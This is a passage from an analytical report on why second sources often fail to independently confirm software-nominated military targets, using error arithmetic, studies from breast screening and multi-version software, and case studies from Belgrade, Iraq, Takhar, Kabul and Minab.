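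The shared-error fraction, b, is the fraction of false nominations that the second source also gets wrong for the same underlying reason. Suppose the second source is the informant whose word put the "arms store" tag on the warehouse. He will wrongly confirm the civilians who were nominated because of that tag, and he may make unrelated mistakes about some of the others. In general,

share of nominated civilians wrongly confirmed = b + (1 − b) × 10%.

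| Shared-error fraction b | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Precision | Fighters lost per civilian spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second source | 900 | 100 | 90% | – |
| 0 | 720 | 10 | 98.6% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 55 | 92.9% | 4 |
| 0.78 | 720 | 80 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 720 | 100 | 87.8% | No civilian spared |

When b is about 0.78, the second source confirms 80 per cent of both civilians and fighters as targets, so the army would get the same result by removing a random fifth of the names. When b is 1, the check removes only fighters from the list.

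A second source can reduce the number of wrongful strikes without improving precision. At b = 0.78 precision has not improved, but the army approves strikes on 20 fewer civilians because it attacks fewer people. That reduction lasts only if commanders accept a shorter list. If they still want 900 fighters on it, the software has to produce 1,250 nominations of the same quality, 125 of them civilians. The army would then approve strikes on about 13 civilians at b = 0, 69 at b = 0.5 and 100 at b = 0.78, the same number as without a second source. The extra nominations would probably be worse than the original ones, since the software would have to take them from lower in its ranking.

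The table assumes that the source confirms 80 per cent of fighters whatever the value of b, but two sources that share mistakes may share correct findings too. A source that repeated the software's verdict would confirm all 1,000 people, leaving precision at 90 per cent and losing no fighters. The fall to 87.8 per cent therefore describes an especially bad source, one that repeats every false nomination and still fails to recognise a fifth of the fighters. The assumption does not affect the number of civilians the army approves as targets, which is 55 at b = 0.5.

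An army with few informants might confirm far fewer than 80 per cent of the fighters. If its source recognised only half of them, precision would fall below 90 per cent once b passed 0.44. The check would still spare some civilians, but the army would lose more targets, and both matter under Wolf's test of feasibility.

An average value of b can also hide a group that gets no protection. Suppose 40 of the 100 civilians are delivery drivers, and the second source mistakes all of them for fighters because of their calls and journeys. It makes independent mistakes about the other 60 and wrongly confirms 6 of them. The average b is 0.4, and precision rises to 94 per cent, but the 46 civilians still on the list include all 40 drivers.

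### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

In the example, the software's precision is 90 per cent, meaning that nine in ten of the people it nominates are fighters. Someone who calls a system "90 per cent accurate" may instead mean that it classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians correctly. In a population with few fighters, a much larger share of the people nominated by such a system would be civilians.

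In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 2 per cent are fighters. The software flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fighters, but it also flags a tenth of the 98,000 civilians, or 9,800 people. Only 1,800 of its 11,600 nominations are fighters, a precision of 15.5 per cent.

The same independent second source would leave 1,440 fighters and 980 civilians on the list. Precision would rise to about 60 per cent, so two in five of the people approved would still be civilians. If the shared-error fraction were 0.5, 5,390 civilians would remain and precision would be 21 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision before any second check, the software would have to classify about 99.8 per cent of the 98,000 civilians correctly, wrongly flagging no more than about 200.

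Legal writing can also confuse the two meanings of "false-positive rate". Wolf defines it as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, which sounds like a share of all civilians. But in his examples, a 99 per cent chance that a nominated person is a target corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, which is a share of nominations.

A system can wrongly flag only a small share of civilians even when all its nominations are wrong. According to the +972 report that Wolf describes, Lavender analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents. Even if all 37,000 people reportedly on its list had been civilians, it would have wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent of the civilians it rated. A spokesman could then have called it 98 per cent accurate on civilians, although every nomination was wrong. An officer deciding whether one source is enough needs to know what share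 of the nominations he receives are correct.

### Searching until something agrees

The calculations so far assume that the army asks one second source and accepts the answer. An analyst under pressure to complete a folder may try an informant, then an intercept, then a neighbour's social media account, and stop when something supports the nomination. Suppose ten independent sources are available and each wrongly confirms a civilian 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is

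1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

About 65 of the 100 civilians in the example would acquire a "second source", so the rule would fail to protect most of the 100. This would happen even though each of the 65 folders contained real evidence that was independent of the software and of every other source.

Searching this way is attractive because it also confirms nearly all the fighters a single attempt would miss. With ten attempts, each 80 per cent likely to succeed, the army would confirm practically all 900 fighters, and precision would be 93 per cent. A commander who looked only at the number of fighters confirmed would conclude that his analysts had become much better at corroboration.

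A rule can prevent this by making analysts name the second source before they know what it will show. Analysts can name several sources if the rule also fixes how many must agree. Suppose they name three independent sources and two must confirm each target. About 806 fighters and 3 civilians would remain, which is more fighters and fewer civilians than with a single source. But if any one of the three were enough, 27 civilians would remain.

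Analysts won't always know beforehand which source has information on a particular man, but they can still write down the order in which they will check sources and record every search, including those that find nothing. An informant's confirmation that the driver is a fighter is weaker evidence if nine other informants did not recognise him as one, so an officer needs all ten answers to judge it.

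### Measured second checks in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best data on how often a second check repeats a false alarm, because follow-up tests show which alarms were false. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34 per cent of the women, the computer hid the first reader's decision from the second reader.

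In the blinded group, first readers recalled 19,456 women, of whom 3,066 proved to have cancer. The other 16,390 recalls were false alarms. Judging from the study's counts and disagreement rates, second readers repeated about 9,000 of these false alarms, or 55 per cent. Second readers recalled about 4 per cent of all women in whom nobody found cancer, so if the two readers' errors had been independent, second readers would have repeated only about 4 per cent of the false alarms.

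Those figures correspond to a shared-error fraction of about 0.53. Among the women whom first readers recalled, 16 per cent had cancer, compared with about 25 per cent among those whom both readers recalled. If the readers' errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 82 per cent. The second reading therefore helped, but far less than its 4 per cent error rate would suggest. In the targeting example, a shared-error fraction of 0.53 leaves 58 civilians on the list and gives a precision of 92.6 per cent.

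Hiding the first reader's decision from the second made only a modest difference. By the same arithmetic, second readers repeated about 62 per cent of the false alarms when they could see the first decision. Some of that gap may come from differences between centres, since most centres blinded either nearly all their second readers or nearly none. The readers seem to have agreed mainly because some harmless lumps look like tumours to both of them.

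Both readers also looked at the same images, so a second reading is more like an officer's review of the software's data than like new evidence. A witness who knows the driver would probably share fewer of the model's errors than a second analyst rereading the driver's call log. The screening figure is therefore a reason for caution about second reviews of the same data, but it may understate how much a new source would help.

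Different kinds of readers may make different errors even on the same image. Researchers in Los Angeles compared false alarms from AI and from radiologists on digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Only 13 per cent of the false positives overlapped, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In 25 of the 71 examinations that both had wrongly flagged, they had marked no findings in common. The AI's own false alarms were most commonly benign calcifications, and the radiologists' were most commonly masses, according to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*. The overlap can't be compared directly with the 55 per cent in the English data, which is a different measure, but it supports requiring a second source of a different type.

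How much a second reader helps also depends on what is in the picture. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits), but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. Similarly, an army that measured only how often its second source corrected false nominations overall could miss that it did so less often for drivers or shopkeepers.

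A second check reduces false alarms only if it can block a decision. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes 99,013 screens in a system where either reader could have a woman recalled. The second reader increased the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. The share of recalled women who had cancer went from 21.0 to 19.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. If an army let a second source add names to its list as well as confirm them, it could find more fighters without protecting more civilians.

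### Separately written software

Engineers who build critical systems have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program for the same task, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Some systems use two programs and stop if they disagree. Swedish State Railways, for example, turned signals red around Gothenburg when its two programs gave different results. A corroboration rule works in much the same way. The army holds its fire unless both sources agree, but the rule doesn't catch a mistake that both sources make, just as comparing two programs doesn't catch an error that both contain.

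In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They published a full account in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, accepted only programs that passed 200 tests, and then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

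Every program was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. A program from California failed in all 323 cases where one from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have coincided even once. Another Californian program failed 260 times, but never in the same case as a Virginian program.

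People at the two universities made some of the same errors even though they had never met, because parts of the task were hard and they misunderstood the same geometry. Two intelligence agencies that have never exchanged a report could likewise both mistake a delivery round for a supply run.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

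In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved much less on a typical program. The worst trios failed 419 times, because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

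In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all of them. The programs' failures also coincided more strongly on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. People whom software wrongly nominates are likely to be difficult cases too, so a source's error rate on ordinary residents may be a poor guide to how well it would protect the wrongly nominated.

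Using another AI model as the second source may help even less. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many of them shared. These models answer questions in text and may behave differently from software that scores people's phone records. Even so, an army could not assume that a second model from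 another supplier would make independent errors.

### What nobody has measured in targeting

The screening and software studies show that a second check usually helps, but much less than it would if the two checks were independent. Neither these studies nor any public study of military targeting gives a value of b for an informant, an intercept or a drone image. The public record also lacks the two rates invented for the worked example: how often a second source confirms a real fighter, and how often it wrongly confirms a civilian whom software has nominated.

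If one nomination in ten is wrong, errors are common enough to test whether a second source is independent, because an army can collect examples fairly quickly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, but that argument applies to extremely low failure rates. A sample of 100 civilians known to have been wrongly nominated would easily show the difference between an independent source and one that shares the algorithm's errors. An independent source of the kind in the example would confirm about 10 of them, while one with a shared-error fraction of 0.5 would confirm about 55.

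Establishing who was a civilian is harder. Radiologists can identify a false alarm when a test finds no cancer, and Knight and Leveson had a trusted program that gave the right answers. An army rarely gets such an answer, especially about people it decided not to attack. If the unit also deletes those people's folders, it can't calculate the detection rate, the number of lost fighters or b.

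## How sources lose their independence before a human sees them

Investigators have reconstructed several military failures in enough detail to show how sources come to share mistakes. People chose the targets in the older cases, and software's role in the most recent, the strike on the school in Minab, is disputed. The cases are still relevant to algorithmic nominations because targeting software draws on the same kinds of databases, reports and identity records. These cases can't show how common such failures are.

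### The databases in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, explained the mistake to a House committee in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

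An intelligence officer had the agency's street address but no coordinates, and none of the three available maps marked its headquarters. The officer estimated the position with land-navigation techniques that the US military teaches for locating distant points, and picked the wrong building. Tenet said these techniques give only an approximate location and nobody should use them to aim bombs.

Staff then ran the coordinates through several databases to look for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away, so the search found nothing. Satellite images didn't help either, because the building had no visible flag or seal.

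Nobody had entered the embassy's move in any of the databases, so searching a second or third one could not expose the mistake. A search would have shown no problem with striking either the embassy or the real headquarters. The databases' agreement would have been strong evidence if separate people had located the embassy for each one.

The later reviews were more strictly circular. An analyst at the American mapping agency had entered the target's coordinates in a database, and reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the target sheet with that entry, so a match showed only that the two sets of numbers were the same. The CIA had held three meetings on the nomination without discussing how the officer had found the building. The package contained no warning about the method, so the reviewers assumed the location was accurate.

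American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report gave the correct address. Nobody asked those people because the embassy wasn't what anyone was looking for. Tenet thought critics made too much of the outdated American map, since city maps go out of date immediately and even some Yugoslav government maps from after 1996 were wrong. But if maps are that unreliable, there is more reason to ask someone who has been there, since a fourth map might have repeated the error.

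One officer nearly stopped the strike. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered information that put the headquarters a block away. Three days before the bombing, he called the task force in Naples. That evening he found more support for his view, but he left for a training course without passing it on. He came back on 7 May and learned that the strike was set for that night. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Officers in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the agency and was a legitimate target.

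His information came from outside the process and contradicted the nomination. A rule that counts supporting sources would not have led anyone to look for him.

### One informant, a hundred reports

In circular reporting, one original report reaches readers by several routes, and they count it as several confirmations. American intelligence on Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion was much like this. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a 2005 report by a panel that answered to the president, traces how the problem developed.

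An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball made up a story that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access to him. It passed his statements to the human-intelligence service of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's collectors saw their role as passing on his information and did not try to vet him.

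In a December 2000 assessment, analysts attributed the claim to a single source and cautioned that they could not confirm it. But in October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives policymakers the agencies' joint view, attributed it to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 97% of the reports on mobile facilities, and three other people had supplied one each.

The estimate would still have passed a two-source rule, or even a four-source rule, because the other three sources were separate people. A reviewer who traced every report to its origin would have counted four. But one of those three was already known to be a fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 without withdrawing his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his story in October 2003, after the invasion.

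Some of the remaining support rested on Curveball's own reports. In a December 2002 memo, a CIA official defended him partly because several foreign services had judged him credible. One foreign service that officially backed him was also receiving his reports, and believed them largely because of their technical detail. Its endorsement added another opinion of the same statements but no new observation of a mobile plant.

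After the invasion of Iraq, coalition forces found two trailers, which the CIA presented as probable mobile weapons plants. When Curveball saw photographs of them, he pointed out components like those he had described. The trailers thus seemed to confirm his story, even though he was helping to identify them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen.

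Before the war, a manager in the CIA's operations directorate objected to the supporting evidence. She argued that it showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also asked whether he could have learned some of what he knew from public material. If he had, a match between his story and that material would have been worthless as corroboration, because the story would have come from it. A CIA weapons analyst answered that Curveball's reporting was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed.

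Satellite images of one site contradicted Curveball by showing a wall across the path that he said the trailers took. Analysts set this evidence aside, partly by speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. The images were collected independently of Curveball, but the analysts already believed him when they interpreted them. Evidence from another intelligence discipline protects against a false report only if the people who read it are willing to change their minds.

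The number of reports also misled people who never saw them all. The WMD Commission found that frequent items on one topic in the president's daily brief seemed to corroborate one another even when they all came from the same source. A CIA division chief heard serious doubts about Curveball in autumn 2002 but thought them "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other reporting on the subject.

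### Two names in Takhar

Accurate sources can still lead to the wrong man if someone has combined two people's records. On 2 September 2010, American special forces bombed an election campaign convoy in Afghanistan's Takhar province. Ten civilians died, according to a Dutch blog post, *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011).

The main independent investigation is Kate Clark's *The Takhar attack*, a 2011 study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group. According to *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, an account of her findings on the blog emptywheel, she spoke to survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers in the unit that carried out the strike. The unit told her that the operation began with information from a detainee in American custody. That information led the unit to one of the detainee's relatives,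 whom it identified as the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of Takhar, a senior post in the movement's parallel administration.

The Americans tracked Muhammad Amin's calls and came to believe that "Zabet Amanullah" was another name for him. Clark found that Amanullah was a different person, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. The strike on the convoy killed Amanullah.

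The US military rejected this conclusion, and at the time of Clark's study the Joint Special Operations Command still maintained that it had killed a Taliban official. The accounts differ on whether the names belonged to one man or two, and evidence that a phone was in the convoy is consistent with both. Clark's account is more persuasive because she heard from both the unit and Afghans with knowledge of the attack, although outsiders can't inspect the military's phone data.

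If she is right, more evidence of the usual kinds would have made the mistake harder to see. Once the records were joined, information about Amin's rank and information about Amanullah's movements would have gone into the same file and seemed to support each other. Amanullah's real past with the Taliban could have made the file look even more convincing.

A doubtful match between records also limits how certain anyone can be about the whole case. Suppose officers are 99 per cent sure that a man called Amin is a commander, 99 per cent sure that a certain phone's user is in the convoy, and 90 per cent sure that the user is Amin. If these judgments are independent,

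chance that the commander is in the convoy = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 88%.

Ten more sources on Amin's rank and ten more on the phone's position could raise the result to 90 per cent at most. To go higher, the officers would need evidence about the match itself.

The detainee's information and the phone tracking came from two intelligence disciplines, so they could have met a simple corroboration rule even if no one tested the match. Asking Afghan officials in the province about Amanullah by name would have tested it. They could probably have told the Americans who he was, because he was taking part in an election campaign.

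Software makes it easier to repeat the mistake of assigning a phone to the wrong person. If an army assigns 100,000 phones to named people with 99 per cent accuracy, 1,000 of them will be in the wrong records. Every model that later uses those records will attribute one person's calls to another.

### How the Kabul cell read its video

The Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias affected how the strike cell in Kabul in August 2021 interpreted what it saw. The cell seemed to have three pieces of evidence: the vehicle's description, its routes and its starting point. Once people suspect a target, that suspicion can influence where they point a sensor and then how they interpret the pictures.

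Suppose a drone crew is looking for a bomber who, according to an intercept, will leave a certain district in a white saloon car. If 200 such cars leave the district that morning and the crew follows the first one it sees, it has a 1 in 200 chance of following the bomber. An analyst may later write that the video matches the intercept on colour, type of car and district. But the crew chose the car because it matched on all three, so the match can't also count as confirmation.

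Interpretation can have an even larger effect. Suppose the driver of a suspect car does five slightly unusual things in a day, such as stopping briefly or loading containers. Each act is 1.5 times as likely if he is a bomber as if he is a civilian, but an analyst who already suspects him treats each as 5 times as likely. Both calculations start with odds of 1 to 20 that he is a bomber and, for simplicity, treat the acts as independent.

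| | Weight given to each act | Combined weight of five acts | Chance that he is a bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.5 | 7.6 | 28% |
| Weight given by a suspicious analyst | 5 | 3,125 | 99% |

The video is the same in both rows. An analyst who moderately overrates each act as evidence ends up almost certain, and longer surveillance makes the error worse because there are more acts to misread.

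A machine nomination can start the same sequence. In the invented delivery driver case, the score of 87 might lead the army to assign a drone to him. The drone films him carrying sacks out of the warehouse that analysts have tagged "arms store", and an analyst who has seen the score writes "moving supplies". The model never used this video, so it would count as independent under a rule that excludes only the model's own inputs. Yet the army has the video only because of the score, and the analyst's description depends on the score and on the old informant's tag.

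The drone recorded new information, and it might have filmed the driver delivering flour to a bakery. The video is useful corroboration if someone who knows neither the score nor the tag would also see a man moving weapons.

### An old label in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The AP, which reconstructed the attack from satellite images, video and interviews, reported that the building had been fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade earlier.

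Estimates of the death toll vary. An early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media settled on 168, according to the AP. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the presenter cited Drop Site News reporting of at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

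American databases still listed the school as a military facility. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates using outdated data from the DIA, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData (2026). The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reported that satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade. The school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

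An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. Accounts differ on how much the analyst understood. Bloomberg describes a note about the changes, but an American official told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. Either way, the people who developed the target did not know what the analyst had found.

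The separation was an old weakness. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder. Its replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. After Belgrade, Tenet promised faster procedures for critical database updates. His promises focused on embassies, and nobody at the time could have foreseen the school case, but in both cases the remedy was to get one known fact into the records that reviewers used.

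#### Why more reviewers did not help

The New Indian Express reports that the target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a mislabelled school, independently of the others, all five would miss only about 3 per cent of such mistakes. But reviewers who trust the same record can all miss the same mistake, so five may offer little more protection than one.

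The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures used were seven years old. That would date them to about when the analyst noticed the changes, so they may have shown the same signs and could have served as a warning. But a specialist who expects a military compound can easily mistake a wall for part of the base's security, so the old label could have affected the reading of the pictures as well as the choice of target.

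Copying an old label also makes it look newer. A target folder from February 2026 carries a recent date even if its central claim is ten years old. Suppose 2 per cent of listed military sites change to civilian use each year. About 18 per cent of the labels would be wrong after ten years and about a third after twenty, however many new documents repeated them. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years old.

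Other checks were weaker than they should have been. The New Indian Express reported that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no one on the team reviewed the site. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the AP that cuts there had stopped staff from updating the lists of protected sites, which they already knew were out of date. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether anyone had used the optional vetting step.

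#### People or software

If some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, as Bloomberg's sources said, they treated the absence of a warning as a second check. But the 2019 note was in a system that the target database could not access.

Other accounts blame people. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises interviews in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation attributed the strike to human intelligence failures. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. A former Pentagon official told the AP that the strike was a natural result of cutting the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

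These explanations are compatible with heavy reliance on Maven, since people left the label in place and others then expected software to catch it. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New Indian Express cautions that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is still unknown whether software or a person first proposed the site, so Minab is not a confirmed case of a mistaken machine nomination.

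The Pentagon's account could settle much of this. The Defense Department accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month, the AP notes. The Minab inquiry began in March 2026, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that it had been nearly complete for several months. Officials wanted to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest. The House and Senate defence bills both contain provisions to force its release.

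It still seems to be unpublished. 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that the Pentagon had not given the reasons for the strike. NPR confirmed that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, but President Trump told reporters in the summer that he didn't think it was. Most of what the public knows about the label, the note and the reliance on Maven therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

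### How training spreads one source's errors

A model can spread an informant's false accusations to people he never mentioned. In the driver's case, suppose the informant falsely named several traders because of his grudge against the wholesaler, and the army trained the model on their records. The model has no information about the grudge, but it learns to give high scores to people who deal with the wholesaler.

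An officer then asks the informant about the people the model has nominated. The informant is likely to accuse the wholesaler's other contacts too. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 civilians and assumes that, within each row, the informant's errors are independent of the model's.

| Civilians | Number | Wrongly nominated by the model | Nominated civilians whom the informant wrongly confirms |
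|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the wholesaler | 1,000 | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Do not deal with him | 9,000 | 90 | about 5 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 190 | about 65 (34%) |

If the officer asked about all 10,000 civilians, the informant would wrongly accuse 600 of the first group and 450 of the second, or 10.5 per cent altogether. He accuses 34 per cent of the civilians whom the model wrongly nominates. The two sources are therefore not independent, because the informant is more than three times as likely to accuse a civilian if the model has wrongly nominated that person. The shared-error fraction is about 0.26.

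Nothing in the driver's folder would reveal this. The informant never reported on him and is not named in the entries that raised the score. Deleting the informant's old reports from the database wouldn't help, because the pattern would remain in the model until engineers retrained it.

A model trained on an informant's labels can reproduce his mistakes when they follow a pattern it can learn, such as false accusations caused by a grudge against one trade or family. The model's output is then not independent of the informant. Random mistakes do less harm. If he had only misremembered a few names, those people would have had little in common, and the false labels would probably have weakened the model's patterns without reproducing his errors.

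Human Rights Watch linked Lavender to a technique that learns from data about people the military already suspects, but the public record does not show which sources made the military suspect them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an informant who confirmed a Lavender nomination had earlier helped train the system, and the officers who questioned him may not have been able to tell either.

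A model's nominations may also become its later training data. If staff record a driver who delivered flour as a member of an armed group after a strike, the next version of the model will be trained on that label, whether or not it is correct. It will then rate other drivers as more likely to be members, although nobody has learned anything new about them. It is not publicly known whether any army has trained a targeting model this way.

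### Findings with no stated author

A model's finding can also seem to have a second source when reports don't separate the model's findings from those of analysts, a problem that former Israeli officials described to the Washington Post. Suppose the model flags the driver, and an analyst at Unit 8200 writes in a summary that he "is assessed to be a member". A brigade copies the sentence into its weekly report. Another analyst, looking for evidence to support the model's nomination, finds the brigade's report and takes it for the judgment of someone who has studied the man. The report only repeats the model's finding, just as the services that seemed to support Curveball's statements were reading his own reports.

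Missing labels would also have made it difficult to enforce Lavender's own rule on "human-derived" intelligence, because a reviewer checking compliance has to know which findings came from people. If the reports didn't record that and the author didn't know, two officers who disagreed about whether a folder met the rule would have no way to find out who was right.

The table below applies the loosest kind of corroboration rule, under which any two reports, sensors or databases that support a nomination are enough.

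| Mechanism | Case | Would a plain two-source count have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reference data | Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | No. Several databases agreed because all of them lacked the embassy's new address. |
| Circular reporting | Iraqi biological weapons, before the 2003 invasion | No. Four people supported the claim on paper, including a known fabricator. |
| Two men's records joined | Takhar, 2010, on Clark's account | Probably not. A detainee's information and phone data could both have counted, and neither tested whether the two names belonged to one man. |
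| One sensor directing and colouring the next | Kabul, 2021 | Probably not. The cell already had several details that seemed to agree. |
| Inherited label | Minab, 2026 | Probably not. The target record and old images could have counted as two sources. |
| Training labels from the confirming source | Invented case of the delivery driver | No. The informant would count as a source from outside the model. |
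| Findings with no stated author | Unit 8200, as former officials described its reports | No. A copied model output could count as an analyst's judgment. |

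## How independence could be tested and preserved

A reviewer can look for signs that two pieces of evidence are not independent by tracing their history, examining the model's behaviour or studying past mistakes. An army can also protect independence in advance by withholding some evidence from the software and the nomination from some analysts. Most of the published evidence for these methods comes from forensic science, robotics and data management, so their value for machine nominations is largely inferred from those fields.

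### Tracing items back to their collectors

To trace provenance, the reviewer starts with the nomination and the proposed second source. For each one, he asks who produced it and what that person or program relied on, and he repeats the questions for every answer until he reaches someone or something that observed the target. If both items trace back to the same informant, sensor or document, they have a common ancestor, and he must work out which claims about the target depend on it.

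A reviewer has to trace the labels people used to interpret an observation as well as the observation itself. In the delivery driver's case, a reviewer who traced only the photographs would stop at a drone's camera and miss the informant behind the "arms store" tag. The reviewer also has to trace how the record was matched to the person and why the item was collected. Tracing why it was collected would show, for instance, that a drone followed the driver only because of his score.

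Tracing exposes circular reports and copied labels, as well as a model's findings if the software labels them as the model's. It can't detect a conversation between two informants before either met the army, because nobody recorded it. It also misses errors that come from the target's circumstances, such as the driver's job.

To test whether two pieces of evidence are independent, reviewers need a record of every step each one passed through. If staff record each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, a six-step chain is complete 74 per cent of the time, and two such chains are both complete only 54 per cent of the time. A reviewer who finds no common source may have missed one because records are missing, and should therefore report an incomplete chain as "unknown" rather than "independent".

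### How people treat repeated reports

Even when tracing succeeds, the officer has to use the result correctly. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people can do this when they know exactly how the reports overlap. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally reliable computers each produced a number. One group saw all four numbers. The other saw computer A's number and three reports, each averaging A's number with that of one other computer.

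In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, but anyone who averaged the four messages would count computer A too heavily and answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, although everyone had passed a quiz on how the reports worked. On a scale from 0 for full correction to 1 for none, participants with overlapping reports had a median score of 0.68, according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix.

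Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the problem but didn't reduce the error. The error disappeared in a smaller version of the problem with two computers and one report, but it returned when participants saw more messages from the same two computers, even though the necessary arithmetic was the same. Participants also did better when only some tasks had overlapping reports and the instructions told them to watch for the difference. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that people mostly struggle with noticing and thinking through the overlap rather than with the arithmetic.

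This suggests that a target folder should list original sources instead of reports. "One informant, repeated in five reports" is easier to judge than five separate entries with a note about provenance at the end. But a warning may not be enough. In the earlier experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people treated redundant evidence as even more independent when the redundancy was more obvious. Hossain and Okui (2019) found in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. It is probably safer for a reviewer to merge the copies before the folder reaches the officer.

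### Re-running the model without the source

A re-run test shows whether the score already includes the proposed second source. Staff remove the source and everything derived from it from the data used for the nomination, then recalculate the score with the same version of the model. The invented scores below show why the derived entries matter when the proposed source is the informant.

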